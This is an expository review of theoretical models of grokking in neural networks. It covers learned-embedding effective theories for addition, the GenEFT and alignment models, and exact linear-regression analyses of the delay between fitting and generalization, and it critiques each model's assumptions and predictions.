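# Solvable and effective-theory models of grokking

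## Grokking and what a solvable model of it has to explain

Grokking occurs when a machine-learning model starts to generalize, meaning it gives right answers on examples it did not train on, long after it has fitted its training data. The error on new examples stays high for a long time, often many times as long as the fitting took, and then drops. Usually, that error is expected to level off or rise once the training error is low. The weights of a full neural network interact in too many ways for anyone to derive the delay directly from the training equations, so theorists look for solvable models, which are learning problems simple enough that they can calculate the course of training, or the state it ends in, either exactly or in a stated limit.

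Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) introduced the name in *Grokking*. They trained a small transformer (the type of network behind current language models) to fill in the missing entries of tables of binary operations, with every number presented as an arbitrary symbol. In their best-known run, they trained it on half of the table for division modulo 97. The network reached near-perfect accuracy on that half in under 1,000 optimization steps, but its accuracy on the other half barely improved until about 100,000 steps and became nearly perfect only near 1,000,000.

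Blanc, Gupta and colleagues had already reported a similar delay in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process* (2019, revised 2020). They tried to recover a 100 × 100 matrix of rank 5 from 2,500 linear measurements, adding fresh random noise to the labels at every training step. The training error quickly fell to zero, and the test error did so on a much longer timescale, which grew as the inverse square of the learning rate. Without the label noise, the training error still fell quickly, but the test error got stuck at a high value. *Omnigrok* (2022) also reports the effect on handwritten digits, film reviews and molecules, though in a slightly non-standard setup and in a weaker form.

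### What a full account must show

Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026), in *To Grok Grokking*, divide grokking into three claims that a theory has to establish: the model fits its training data early, its test performance stays poor long after that, and it eventually generalizes. Each claim needs its own argument, and theories have often failed to establish one of them. Boursier and co-authors proved in 2025 that training with a penalty on large weights can pass through two phases, but Xu and colleagues object that they did not prove that the early solution performs badly on new data or that the later one performs well. In a 2024 analysis of clustered XOR data by a different Xu and co-authors, a network overfits after a single step and ends with perfect test accuracy, but the analysis doesn't rule out that generalization starts at step two.

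A solvable model should also predict the length of the delay as a function of things an experimenter can set, such as the amount of data or the learning rate. It should also predict the phase boundary, meaning the parameter values that separate early, delayed and absent generalization. The experiments of Power and colleagues illustrate what these predictions have to account for. For one operation, with 25–30% of the table as training data, removing a further 1% of the data raised the median time to generalization by 40–50%. With plenty of data, the training and test curves ran close together and there was hardly any delay. For some operations, including x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the network did not generalize within the step budget even with 95% of the table.

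Both quantities depend on the chosen targets. Xu and colleagues define the grokking time as the number of steps from the last step at which training error is at least ε to the first step at which test error is at most c. Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, define the time to a target as infinite if the model never reaches it, so failure is the extreme case of delay. Experiments have to stop at some point, so the phase boundaries they find depend partly on how long the runs last. Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, sort training runs by whether training and validation accuracy pass 90% within 100,000 steps. If both do, and the gap between them is at least 1,000 steps, the run counts as grokking. By that rule the well-known division run would count as memorization, because its test accuracy rose too late.

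### The terms

Many of these models have a teacher and a student. The teacher is a fixed function that produces the labels, and the student is a model that learns to imitate it. The student has weights θ and output f(x), and its training loss is often the mean squared error over the n training examples, (1/n) Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)². The test loss is the average squared error over new inputs from the same source. Accuracy is a thresholded loss that records only whether each answer is good enough. With two classes, an answer is good enough if the output has the right sign. For numerical labels, *Grokking in Linear Estimators* (Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai, 2023) counts an answer as right when its squared error is below a chosen threshold, and argues that the sudden rise in accuracy can be an artefact of that choice.

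Gradient descent repeatedly moves the weights a small step downhill on the training loss. Gradient flow is its limit for infinitely small steps, the differential equation dθ/dt = −∇L(θ), where s steps at learning rate η correspond to a time t = ηs. Theorists prefer gradient flow because differential equations are easier to solve than sequences of discrete updates.

Weight decay adds the penalty (λ/2)‖θ‖² to the loss and so the term −λθ to the gradient flow. A weight that the data do not affect then shrinks as exp(−λt), which is very slow if λ is small. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) describes the limit of infinitesimal weight decay and unlimited time, in which training first minimizes the loss and then shrinks the weights as far as it can without raising the loss. Power and colleagues found that weight decay more than halved the data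 their networks needed, compared with most other interventions. But their division run grokked without any, so weight decay cannot be the whole explanation.

The remaining terms concern what changes inside a network. Kernel regression predicts the label of a new input from its similarity to the training inputs, f(x) = Σ cᵢK(x, xᵢ), where the similarity function K (the kernel) stays the same throughout and training adjusts only the coefficients cᵢ. Every neural network has a kernel of this kind at each moment of training, the neural tangent kernel or NTK:

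K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′),

with the gradients taken over the weights. Its value is large for two inputs if a weight change that moves the output on one also moves the output on the other. Write r for the list of errors on the training examples. Under gradient flow on half the sum of squared errors, and without weight decay, dr/dt = −Kr. If K is constant, the error splits into independent components, one for each eigenvector of K, and each decays exponentially at a rate equal to its eigenvalue.

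A network for which K barely changes is in the lazy regime. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) explain in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* that such a network is effectively linear in its weights. It can still learn a nonlinear function of the input, but with squared loss it behaves as kernel regression with its initial kernel. In the rich regime, the internal features and K change to suit the task. Simon and colleagues illustrate the difference by repeating a 2019 experiment by Chizat and co-authors, in which a student with 200 hidden units imitates a teacher with three. When the student's output is multiplied by 0.1, its weights grow and cluster around the teacher's directions. When the multiplier is 30, the weights hardly move, but the loss still falls because tiny changes in the weights produce large changes in the output. The student can therefore fit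 the data without building new features.

### Two clocks

The simplest way to get a delay is to let two errors decay at different speeds. Suppose the training error at time t is exp(−t), the test error is exp(−t/100), and the target for both is 0.01. The training error reaches the target at t = ln 100 ≈ 4.6, when the test error is still 0.955. The test error reaches it at t = 100 ln 100 ≈ 460. All three claims hold, but nothing special happens at t = 460, because the test error has been falling at the same relative rate since the start.

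If the slow rate is r instead of 1/100 and the target is ε, the delay is (1/r − 1) ln(1/ε). The delay is zero at r = 1 and grows without limit as r shrinks, and at r = 0 the model never generalizes. With r = 1/100, tightening the target from 0.01 to 0.001 lengthens the delay from about 456 to about 684 with no change in the model, so a delay reported without its targets means little. Papers on grokking commonly plot time on a logarithmic axis, where the two curves have the same shape and the slow one is shifted to the right by a factor of 100. On that axis, a steady decline looks like a long plateau followed by a sudden drop.

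The linear model of Levi and colleagues shows how training and test error can fall on different time scales in one model trained on one loss. If the training inputs have a hundred times less variance along one direction in weight space than along another, the gradient for the same error is a hundred times smaller along that weak direction, so the error there shrinks a hundred times more slowly. The low variance also makes this slow mode count a hundred times less in the training loss, but it counts fully in the test loss if new inputs vary equally along both directions. With equal initial errors, the training error is then exp(−t) + 0.01 exp(−t/100) and the test error is exp(−t) + exp(−t/100). The training error falls below 0.01 at about t = 7.3, and the test error does so at about t = 460.

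The two decaying exponentials in this example can only fall, so they cannot reproduce the division run of Power and colleagues, where validation loss rose between about step 100 and step 100,000 before it came down. Something in the early fit must make predictions on new inputs worse to produce that rise.

A model of grokking mainly has to explain the slow timescale, and the models that follow explain it in different ways. The training inputs may hardly vary in some directions, as above. Weight decay may be the only force that removes leftover initial weights. The useful feature may be faint, or the network may have to leave the lazy regime before it can represent the answer. Different causes can produce the same scaling of the delay. Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, derive a delay proportional to 1/(ηλ) for networks whose features change after the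 fit, and note that linear models with fixed features give the same scaling. A measured delay that doubles when λ halves is therefore good evidence that weight decay sets the timescale, but it reveals little about what happens inside the network during the delay.

### Kinds of theoretical claim

Results in this field range from exact formulas to informed guesses that happen to fit.

An exact solution gives the errors at every moment for the problem as posed. Levi and colleagues have one for their linear student under gradient flow. It gives the training and test losses at any time t from the training inputs and the initial gap between student and teacher. But the formula contains the whole covariance matrix of the training inputs, so it does not show directly how the delay depends on the amount of data.

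To find it, they take a large-system limit in which the input dimension d and the number of samples n go to infinity while their ratio γ = d/n stays constant. Random matrix theory then gives the distribution of the matrix's eigenvalues. They make further approximations for late times and small thresholds to get a formula for the delay. The formula is therefore approximate, although its derivation has an exact starting point, and Xu and colleagues criticise the analysis for lacking formal guarantees. The formula still agrees closely with simulations at d = 1,000, without any fitted parameters. It matters how large a system has to be before the limit describes it, and also how the limit is approached. Gning and Dohmatob find different behaviour when γ stays below 1 and when γ approaches 1 as the system grows. Statistical physics also uses limits of this kind, and *Grokking at the Edge of Linear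 Separability* (2024) lists among the solvable models one by Rubin and co-authors that treats grokking as a first-order transition, a jump between two distinct states.

For finite systems, Xu and colleagues prove bounds on the delay in linear regression with weight decay. They give an upper bound on the step at which the training error falls below its target and a lower bound on the step at which the test error falls below its own. The bounds hold with high probability, provided there are enough samples, the features sufficiently outnumber them, and λ is small enough. The proof uses no uncontrolled approximations, but it guarantees only a minimum delay, and the true delay could be much longer. In their simulations, which by default used 100 samples and 1,000 features, the measured times followed the bounds well. Simon and colleagues think that deep learning theory as a whole is moving away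 from rigorous worst-case bounds and towards accurate predictions of average behaviour.

An effective theory follows a few chosen quantities and replaces the rest of the network with an assumption. Liu and colleagues follow only the embeddings, the vectors that represent the input symbols, and assume that these change by gradient descent on a simplified loss that leaves out the rest of the network. They do not derive this assumption from the true training equations. The evidence for it is that its predictions resemble the behavior of trained networks, though Liu and colleagues describe the agreement on the time to generalize as qualitative.

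Many papers mix these types, which can make the word "theorem" misleading. Pracher and colleagues first prove that with weight decay and a constant NTK, some error always remains after the fit. They then reduce the network to two equations, one for the error along a single task-relevant direction and one for the strength of the NTK along it. They assume that the coupling between the two is positive and locally constant. Their second theorem correctly describes the equilibrium of these equations, but only experiments can settle whether a network follows them, so they also trained networks on an 84 × 90 grid of learning rates and weight decays.

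## Addition with learned embeddings: the first effective theory

Liu and colleagues built their effective theory around ordinary addition of the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1. The network receives the numbers as arbitrary symbols, so nothing in the input shows that 3 lies between 2 and 4. For each number k it holds a trainable vector Eₖ, the embedding. To answer i + j it adds the two embeddings and passes the sum to a decoder, which is a small multilayer network:

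(i, j) ↦ Dec(Eᵢ + Eⱼ).

The embeddings and the decoder train together. The target for each answer is either a fixed random vector (regression) or a class label (classification). Since i + j and j + i count as one example, there are p(p + 1)/2 examples, or 55 for p = 10, the value used in most of the toy experiments.

### Parallelograms

Suppose the embeddings lie at equal steps along a line, Eₖ = a + kb. Then Eᵢ + Eⱼ = 2a + (i + j)b, which depends only on the answer. A decoder that has learned 6 + 8 = 14 will also get 5 + 9 right, because it receives exactly the same vector. The whole line isn't necessary for this. It is enough that the four embeddings involved satisfy

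Eᵢ + Eⱼ = Eₘ + Eₙ,

which makes them the corners of a parallelogram.

Two propositions connect parallelograms to the training loss. Take two training pairs, (i, j) and (m, n), and suppose the training loss is zero.

*If the embeddings form a parallelogram, then i + j = m + n.* The decoder receives the same vector for both pairs, so it gives the same output. At zero loss, that output is the target for both i + j and m + n. Different sums have different targets, so i + j must equal m + n.

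*If i + j = m + n and the decoder is injective, then the embeddings form a parallelogram.* An injective decoder never maps two different vectors to the same output. At zero loss, it gives the same output for both pairs, so its input must be the same vector for both.

The theory depends on the decoder being injective, because injectivity turns the training pairs into linear equations that the embeddings must satisfy. Real decoders need not be injective. A flexible one can map two distant vectors to the same output and so fit the training data without any parallelograms in the embeddings.

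Liu and colleagues measure how much structure a trained network has with the representation quality index (RQI), which is the number of parallelograms that the embeddings form, within a small tolerance, divided by the number they would form if they were equally spaced on a line. Random embeddings almost always have an RQI of 0. The parallelograms also give a predicted accuracy, which is the fraction of pairs in the full table that are either training pairs or linked to a training pair by a parallelogram. For p = 10 and one-dimensional embeddings, this prediction agreed well with the accuracy of trained networks.

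A perfect index does not guarantee a perfect score. With p = 10, the sums 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 8 + 9 and 9 + 9 each have an answer that no other pair gives, so if the training set omits one of them, the model cannot infer its answer from a parallelogram. When the embeddings have many dimensions, the index can also be far too low. If they are equally spaced along one axis and random along the others, the index is near 0, but the decoder can still generalize by using only the evenly spaced axis.

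### The effective loss and the predicted time

The theory's simplified loss measures how far the embeddings are from satisfying the parallelogram equations. Let P be the set of those equations that the training pairs imply, and |P| their number. The effective loss is

ℓ_eff = ℓ₀/Z₀, with ℓ₀ = (1/|P|) Σ |Eᵢ + Eⱼ − Eₘ − Eₙ|² and Z₀ = Σ |Eₖ|²,

where the first sum runs over P and the second over all numbers. Liu and colleagues assume that the embeddings, shifted to mean zero and rescaled, follow gradient flow on ℓ_eff.

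Minimizing the numerator pulls together sums that have the same answer. Doing only this could also shrink all the embeddings to zero, which satisfies every equation but is useless. Dividing by Z₀ prevents this because multiplying every embedding by the same factor then leaves the loss unchanged, so gradient flow keeps their overall scale, and therefore Z₀, constant. The paper also gives the sum of the embeddings, Σ Eₖ, as a conserved quantity, but its proof omits a term. The sum stays constant only if it starts at zero, as it does once the embeddings are centred.

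Every coordinate obeys the same equations, so one dimension is enough. Stack the embeddings into a vector R = (E₀, …, Eₚ₋₁) and write the equations as a matrix A with one row each, so that ℓ₀ = |AR|²/|P|. The dynamics are then linear:

dR/dt = −HR, with H = 2AᵀA/(|P|Z₀).

This form omits a term that rescales all of R without changing its shape. The component of R along each eigenvector of H decays independently as exp(−λᵢt), where λ₁ ≤ λ₂ ≤ λ₃ ≤ … are the eigenvalues of H. These eigenvalues are unrelated to the weight decay λ, which does not appear in the theory.

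The two smallest eigenvalues are always zero, because shifting all the embeddings or stretching the line breaks none of the equations. The slowest part that can decay is therefore the one that belongs to λ₃. With learning rate η for the embeddings, it shrinks by a factor of e in

1/(λ₃η) steps.

If λ₃ is also zero, the training pairs allow some arrangement other than an equally spaced line, and any component of that arrangement in the random initialization never decays. The eigenvalue λ₃ therefore determines both the waiting time and the boundary beyond which the line never forms.

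1/(λ₃η) estimates the time from the start of training until the embeddings become structured. It therefore approximates the delay only if the network fits its training data much earlier, and we cannot use ℓ_eff to check this because it contains no decoder.

### The numbers 0 to 3

With p = 4 there are ten pairs and only three possible parallelogram equations:

- E₀ + E₂ = 2E₁, from 0 + 2 = 1 + 1
- E₁ + E₃ = 2E₂, from 1 + 3 = 2 + 2
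- E₀ + E₃ = E₁ + E₂, from 0 + 3 = 1 + 2

The equation E₀ + E₂ = 2E₁ places E₁ halfway between E₀ and E₂, and E₁ + E₃ = 2E₂ places E₂ halfway between E₁ and E₃. Each equation leaves one of the four embeddings unconstrained, but together they force equal spacing. E₁ + E₂ then equals E₀ + E₃, so if the training set contains the four pairs behind these two equations and also 0 + 3, the network can work out 1 + 2 without training on it.

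In this theory, logically redundant data can still speed up generalization. Adding the two halfway equations gives E₀ + E₃ = E₁ + E₂, so a training set that also implies this equation has no new constraint. With only the two halfway equations, the eigenvalues of AᵀA are 0, 0, 2 and 10. The slow mode, with eigenvalue 2, is a bend, (1, −1, −1, 1), in which the outer numbers move one way and the inner numbers the other. The coefficients of the added equation match this bend, so including it raises the smallest nonzero eigenvalue from 2 to 6 and leaves the 10 unchanged. Since ℓ₀ averages over the equations, the relevant rate rises from 2/2 = 1 to 6/3 = 2, which halves the predicted time.

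Liu and colleagues trained networks on all six pairs that appear in these equations. With these pairs, an injective decoder would force the embeddings into an equally spaced line, but the trained networks formed every partial structure that the equations allow, depending on hyperparameters and random seed. They formed more parallelograms when the decoder learned ten times more slowly than the embeddings than when it learned ten times faster.

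### The critical amount of data

For general p, the line needs p − 2 independent equations, and a rough count shows how much data that takes. If k training pairs share an answer, they give k − 1 independent equations, so a training set of n pairs with s different answers gives at most n − s. For p = 10, the line needs eight equations. A random draw of 22 of the 55 pairs (40%) has 13.7 different answers on average, so it gives at most about 8.3 equations on average. With 16 pairs, that average is below five.

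Liu and colleagues calculated the number of zero eigenvalues for many training sets and found that the probability of a unique line rises sharply at a data fraction of about 0.4. In trained networks, the number of steps until the index passed 0.95 also had a transition at that fraction. This is the theory's best result because the threshold was not fitted to the networks. They also studied the six permutations of three objects, using matrices as embeddings and multiplying them instead of adding, and measured the transition at about 0.5.

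However, the value 0.4 is for p = 10. The number of pairs grows as p²/2 and the number of equations needed grows only as p, so the critical fraction should fall as p grows. For ordinary addition with p = 97, 6% of the pairs give enough equations by the same count, though they may not all be independent. The paper also cites agreement with the original experiments of Power and colleagues, but those used tables of about this size and needed far more than 6% of the pairs, so the resemblance to 0.4 is weak evidence for the theory.

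Above the threshold, λ₃ increases on average with the amount of data, so the predicted time falls. The measured times also fall, but their values differ from the predictions. For one-dimensional embeddings, the paths from the theory and from a trained network looked alike, and both took about 3/(λ₃η) steps to settle into a line. By then the slow mode should have shrunk to about 5% of its initial size.

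### Four phases

Liu and colleagues then varied the training settings. Their 100,000-step rule for recognizing grokking, described earlier, sorts the runs into four phases.

| Phase | Training accuracy passes 90% | Validation accuracy passes 90% | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | yes | yes | under 1,000 steps |
| Grokking | yes | yes | 1,000 steps or more |
| Memorization | yes | no | – |
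| Confusion | no | no | – |

Most of these runs used p = 10, with 45 pairs for training and 10 for validation. One sweep varied the learning rates of the embeddings and the decoder, each between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻². Another fixed the embedding learning rate at 10⁻³ and varied the decoder's learning rate and weight decay. Further sweeps varied the batch size, the initial spread of the embeddings and their weight decay.

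A fast decoder with slow embeddings led to memorization. A very slow decoder with fast embeddings generalized late, because the decoder took so long to train. Comprehension occurred when the embeddings learned somewhat faster than the decoder. A fast decoder under heavy weight decay led to confusion. Small initial embeddings and large batches favoured comprehension, and weight decay on the embeddings made little difference. In the sweeps over the decoder's learning rate and weight decay, grokking lay between comprehension and memorization. Liu and colleagues concluded that grokking is a symptom of badly tuned hyperparameters.

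The boundaries are coarse, since one wrong answer out of ten moves the validation accuracy by ten percentage points. The effective theory doesn't predict them, because it leaves out the decoder. The training set has the same size throughout, so λ₃ cannot explain why one decoder learning rate gives comprehension and another gives memorization.

### Testing the assumptions

The paper partially derives the effective loss. It takes a linear decoder, Dec(x) = Mx + b, and lets its learning rate go to zero. Two sums with the same answer then attract each other with a force proportional to the distance between them, and adding up these attractions gives ℓ₀. The paper adds the division by Z₀ by hand. In this limit the network can fit its training data only by moving the embeddings. The derivation therefore leaves out the decoder's learning, which produces the quick memorization that precedes grokking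 in real networks.

A more recent experiment suggests that the linear algebra itself is sound. Rydel (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning*, trained embeddings directly on additive constraints, with no nonlinear decoder. Each fact states that entity a stands in relation r to entity b, and its error is xₐ + r − x_b. The matrix AᵀA again determines which unseen facts follow from the training facts, and how quickly the model can infer them. In the simplest version, the median time for a rule to become usable ranged from 4,000 to 21,438 epochs across 16 rules, and every prediction was within one 25-epoch measuring interval of the observed time. When the facts left a rule undetermined, further training on them hardly changed the accuracy on unseen cases. Adding one well-placed fact raised it to 77% within 2,000 epochs, compared with 11% without the fact. So when the embeddings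 follow linear constraints, the eigenvalues of AᵀA predict the timing almost exactly. The errors in the times predicted by Liu and colleagues probably arise because their theory leaves out the decoder.

Other experiments have examined whether the embeddings are the slow part. *Tracing the Path to Grokking* (2025) reports that freezing the embedding layer suppresses grokking. *Let Me Grok for You* (2025) compares ready-made embeddings for addition modulo 113, with a quarter of the addition table as training data. One-hot vectors, which carry no information about the numbers, produced the usual delay, and so did embeddings from a GPT model. With binary digits or Fourier features (sines and cosines of the number), the network improved continuously. Binary digits did not remove the jump for modular multiplication, so an embedding helps only if its structure suits the operation. These results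 fit the theory's general picture, but they don't test its claims about parallelograms or its formula for λ₃.

For modular addition, embeddings cannot satisfy every Euclidean parallelogram equation unless they all collapse to one point. Modulo 3, 0 + 0 equals 1 + 2 and 1 + 1 equals 0 + 2, which requires 2E₀ = E₁ + E₂ and 2E₁ = E₀ + E₂. Subtracting gives 3E₀ = 3E₁, so E₀ and E₁ are equal, and E₂ must equal them too. The same happens for any p, because p equal steps would have to lead back to the start, so each step must be zero. The transformer that Liu and colleagues trained on addition modulo 53 arranged its embeddings in a circle as it generalized. On a circle, the sums of embedding pairs with the same answer lie on a line through the centre, at different distances from the centre, and the decoder has to ignore the distance. The paper acknowledges this limitation of Euclidean parallelograms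 and suggests defining parallelograms by what the decoder can distinguish. The periodic solutions themselves are the subject of the later proofs about modular addition.

### Later effective theories

Baek, Liu and Tegmark (2024), in *GenEFT*, let the decoder learn too. Their tasks are yes-or-no relations among 30 elements, such as "equal modulo 3" or "greater than". They follow two nearby embeddings that should give the same output, and treat the decoder as linear in that small region. In one dimension, let a be the decoder's slope and c half the distance between the embeddings. With learning rates η_A for the decoder and η_x for the embeddings, gradient flow gives

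da/dt = −2η_A c²a and dc/dt = −η_x a²c.

The error can vanish in two ways. The embeddings can merge (c → 0), which Baek and colleagues identify with generalization, or the decoder can become flat (a → 0) while the embeddings stay apart, which they identify with memorization. The quantity

C = a²/(2η_A) − c²/η_x

stays constant during training, so the starting values decide the outcome. The embeddings merge if C is positive and stay apart if it is negative.

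These equations also imply a delay. Once the slope has settled, the distance shrinks at the rate η_x a₀² − 2η_A c₀², where a₀ and c₀ are the starting values. The rate goes to zero exactly where C does, so merging takes longer as the settings approach memorization. That would explain why grokking lies between comprehension and memorization in the earlier phase diagrams.

The experiments in the same paper support the formula less well than the paper claims. According to the formula, only the ratio of the two learning rates matters, so the boundary should have a slope of +1 on logarithmic axes. The paper instead gives both the expected and observed slopes as −1, and its rule of thumb that the *product* of the two rates has to stay below about 10⁻⁷ also contradicts the formula. The boundary did stay in place when the decoder's weight decay changed, which is at least consistent with the formula.

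Baek and colleagues also estimate the critical amount of data by counting bits. Dividing 30 elements into three classes takes 30 log₂ 3 ≈ 48 bits, and each training example supplies at most one bit, so a network needs at least 48 of the 900 pairs. Their networks needed somewhat more, and the excess was smallest when the decoder was simple and suited the relation.

van Rossem and Saxe (2024), in *When Representations Align*, also follow two data points, but allow both the map into the hidden layer and the map out of it to be any smooth function. After they fitted two effective learning rates, their equations matched the training of several different architectures on a two-example dataset. With small initial weights, the hidden representations of inputs with the same label merge. With large ones, they stay roughly where the initialization put them, because the decoder can fit each point separately.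 This may be why small initial embeddings favoured comprehension in the 2022 sweeps. van Rossem and Saxe see no clear way to extend the theory to larger datasets, and it failed for a two-layer network on a four-example task.

For modular addition, *Clustering and Alignment* (Muşat, 2024) adds the forces that ℓ_eff leaves out. Sums with the same answer attract each other, sums with different answers repel each other more strongly the closer they are, and a third force lines up sums with the same answer along a direction from the origin. Simulated particles under these forces formed the same grids and circles as the two-dimensional embeddings of trained networks. With all forces at equal strength, 17 of 100 simulations produced circles, compared with 0 to 18 per hundred trained networks, depending on weight decay. The force laws are plausible guesses about what the gradients do, and they do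 not give a formula for the delay.

Musat's later paper, *The Geometry of Grokking* (2025), takes the opposite limit to the frozen decoder by assuming that the decoder is always the best possible one for the current embeddings. The training loss is therefore zero from the start, and only weight decay moves the embeddings, towards arrangements that a decoder with smaller weights can fit. In simulations of these dynamics for addition modulo 37, with 70% of the pairs as training data, test accuracy stayed at chance for the first 500 steps and became perfect after about 2,000.

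Here the embeddings move at a speed proportional to the weight decay λ, so halving λ should double the delay before generalization. In the theory of Liu and colleagues, sums with the same answer attract each other directly, so halving λ should not affect the delay. Their own transformer results suggest that weight decay does matter, since a moderate amount of it on the decoder made generalization come much earlier.

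## Linear regression on random data

The embedding theories all replace part of the network with an assumption. Levi and colleagues avoid this by choosing a task so simple that the model has no representation to learn. Each input x consists of d independent standard Gaussian numbers. The teacher labels each input with T·x, where T is a fixed random weight vector, and the student outputs S·x with trainable weights S. The labels contain no noise, so a student with S = T is always right. The student trains on n inputs by gradient flow on the mean squared error, at first without weight decay.

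Only the error vector D = S − T matters. The student's error on an input is D·x, and averaging its square gives

L_train = DᵀΣD and L_test = |D|².

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, the average of xxᵀ over the sample. Over all possible inputs this average is the identity matrix, so it drops out of the test loss. The gradient of the training loss is 2ΣD, so with learning rate η and t counted in training steps,

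dD/dt = −2ηΣD, and therefore D(t) = exp(−2ηΣt)D₀.

Along an eigenvector of Σ with eigenvalue ν, an initial error c shrinks to c exp(−2ηνt) by time t. This error contributes νc² exp(−4ηνt) to the training loss and c² exp(−4ηνt) to the test loss. Directions with small eigenvalues therefore behave like the weak direction in the earlier two-direction example. That direction was weak by design, whereas here all directions are equally strong in the population and some are weak in the training data only because of random sampling.

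The two losses also obey an exact relation for any training set:

dL_test/dt = −4η L_train.

The test loss falls at a speed proportional to the training loss, so the student's predictions on new inputs improve slowly once it has fitted its training data.

### The eigenvalues of a random sample

In the large-system limit, where γ = d/n stays fixed, the eigenvalues of Σ follow the Marchenko–Pastur distribution. For γ < 1 its density is

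p(ν) = √((ν₊ − ν)(ν − ν₋)) / (2πγν), with ν± = (1 ± √γ)²,

between ν₋ and ν₊, and zero elsewhere. With far more samples than dimensions, both edges approach 1, all directions learn at the same speed and the delay vanishes. With less data the eigenvalues spread out. They run from 0.086 to 2.9 at γ = 0.5, and from 0.0026 to 3.8 at γ = 0.9.

Since S and T start out random, Levi and colleagues assume that the initial error is spread evenly over the eigenvectors. The training loss is then the average of ν exp(−4ηνt) over the distribution, and the test loss is the average of exp(−4ηνt), both in units of the initial test loss. The long-run behavior depends on γ.

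**γ < 1.** Every eigenvalue is positive, so both losses go to zero and the student always generalizes in the end.

**When γ = 1**, the lower edge of the distribution reaches zero, so some directions converge arbitrarily slowly. The test loss still goes to zero, but as 1/(2√(πηt)), which is slower than any exponential.

When γ > 1, the n training inputs span only n of the d dimensions. The other d − n directions have eigenvalue zero, and the student's error along them never changes. They make up a fraction 1 − 1/γ of all directions, so the training loss goes to zero while the test loss levels off at 1 − 1/γ of its initial value, or a third at γ = 1.5.

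The value γ = 1 is also the interpolation threshold of this model. When there are at least as many dimensions as samples, the student can fit any labels, so a low training loss is no longer evidence that it has learned the teacher. Simulations at γ = 0.1, 0.9 and 1.5 closely followed the predicted loss curves.

### The delay

Write ε for the tolerance, the squared error below which an answer counts as right. The errors D·x are Gaussian with variance L, so the accuracy is a fixed function of the loss:

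accuracy = erf(√(ε/2L)),

where erf is the error function. It reaches about 95% when L = ε/4. The delay is therefore the time between the training loss reaching ε/4 and the test loss reaching ε/4.

Late in training, only the directions near the smallest eigenvalue ν₋ still have any error. They count ν₋ times as much in the training loss as in the test loss, so L_test ≈ L_train/ν₋, and both losses shrink roughly as exp(−4ην₋t). After the training loss has reached its target, the test loss still has to fall by a factor of 1/ν₋, which takes ln(1/ν₋)/(4ην₋) steps. Inserting ν₋ = (1 − √γ)² gives the published formula:

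delay ≈ ln(1/(1 − √γ)) / (2η(1 − √γ)²).

The tolerance has dropped out, but only because the derivation assumes that it is tiny. The training loss must reach its target so late that the slowest directions already dominate. For η = 0.01 the formula gives about 41 steps at γ = 0.1, 716 at γ = 0.5 and 56,000 at γ = 0.9. The experiments used ε = 0.001, which isn't small enough for these values to be accurate. Solving the averaged loss equations at that tolerance gives shorter delays:

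| γ | Training target reached (steps) | Test target reached (steps) | Delay | Delay by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 273 | 296 | 23 | 41 |
| 0.5 | 730 | 1,160 | 430 | 716 |
| 0.9 | 2,400 | 22,900 | 20,500 | 56,000 |
| 1 | 2,700 | 130 million | 130 million | infinite |

At γ = 0.9 the slowest directions take about 9,500 steps to reduce their share of the loss by a factor of e, and the training loss reaches its target well before that. The formula correctly predicts the strong dependence on γ but overestimates the delay by a factor of 1.7 to 2.8. Raising the tolerance from 0.001 to 0.1 at γ = 0.9 cuts the delay from 20,500 steps to about 2,000.

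Close to γ = 1 the formula becomes 2 ln(2/(1 − γ))/(η(1 − γ)²), so halving the distance to the threshold more than quadruples the delay. The delay diverges at γ = 1 only in the limit of zero tolerance. With a fixed tolerance, the delay there is finite but very large, about 4/(πηε²), and making the tolerance ten times smaller makes the delay a hundred times longer. The same shrinking eigenvalue explains why Gning and Dohmatob find different behaviour in their model when γ approaches 1 as the system grows. The smallest eigenvalue stays away from zero only if γ is fixed below 1.

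### Initialization, outputs and noise

Multiplying the student's initial weights by α multiplies both losses by (1 + α²)/2, which has the same effect as tightening the tolerance by that factor. This doesn't change the delay in the limiting formula, but at a realistic tolerance, larger weights lengthen it modestly. At γ = 0.9, making the weights ten times larger increases the delay from 20,500 steps to about 36,000.

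Increasing the number of outputs, k, has two opposing effects on the delay. It lowers the effective learning rate, η/k, which stretches both curves and the gap between them. But Levi and colleagues also scale the initial weights so that the starting error per output is 1/k, while the tolerance per output stays the same. With several thousand outputs and ε = 0.001, an untrained student would count as right on nearly every input. The delay therefore first rises with k because training slows, then falls because the accuracy measure becomes too lenient to detect errors. At γ = 0.9, the delay peaks near 50 outputs.

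The treatment of label noise is the weakest part of the analysis. The paper argues that noise leaves the student's training unchanged and only adds a constant to the test loss, so accuracy levels off below 100%. This is true of noise in the test labels, but fixed noise in the training labels enters the gradient, so the student learns it along with the teacher's function. For γ < 1, standard least-squares theory gives an extra test error of σ²γ/(1 − γ), where σ² is the noise variance, or 9σ² at γ = 0.9. The directions that are learned most slowly amplify the noise most, so the long training needed to remove the last of the initial error also adds most of the error from noise.

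### Weight decay

Levi and co-authors also solve the case with weight decay, although Xu and colleagues write that the paper does not include it. A penalty of strength λ adds λ/2 to every eigenvalue, so all directions learn faster, but the student ends up with only a fraction ν/(ν + λ/2) of the teacher's weight along a direction with eigenvalue ν.

For γ < 1 this leaves a permanent test error. When λ is small, the paper's full solution implies that the test loss levels off at λ²/(8(1 − γ)³), half the value given by its simplified late-time formula. The training loss levels off at a value smaller by a factor of (1 − γ)², so the student can fit its training data without ever reaching the test target. At γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.001, this happens once λ exceeds about 0.0016.

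The paper also gives a shorter delay for weight decay, ln(1 + √γ)/(2η(1 − √γ)²). This is the time between the training and test losses levelling off, each at its own floor. It is not the delay in reaching a common target, because the test loss never reaches that target with weight decay.

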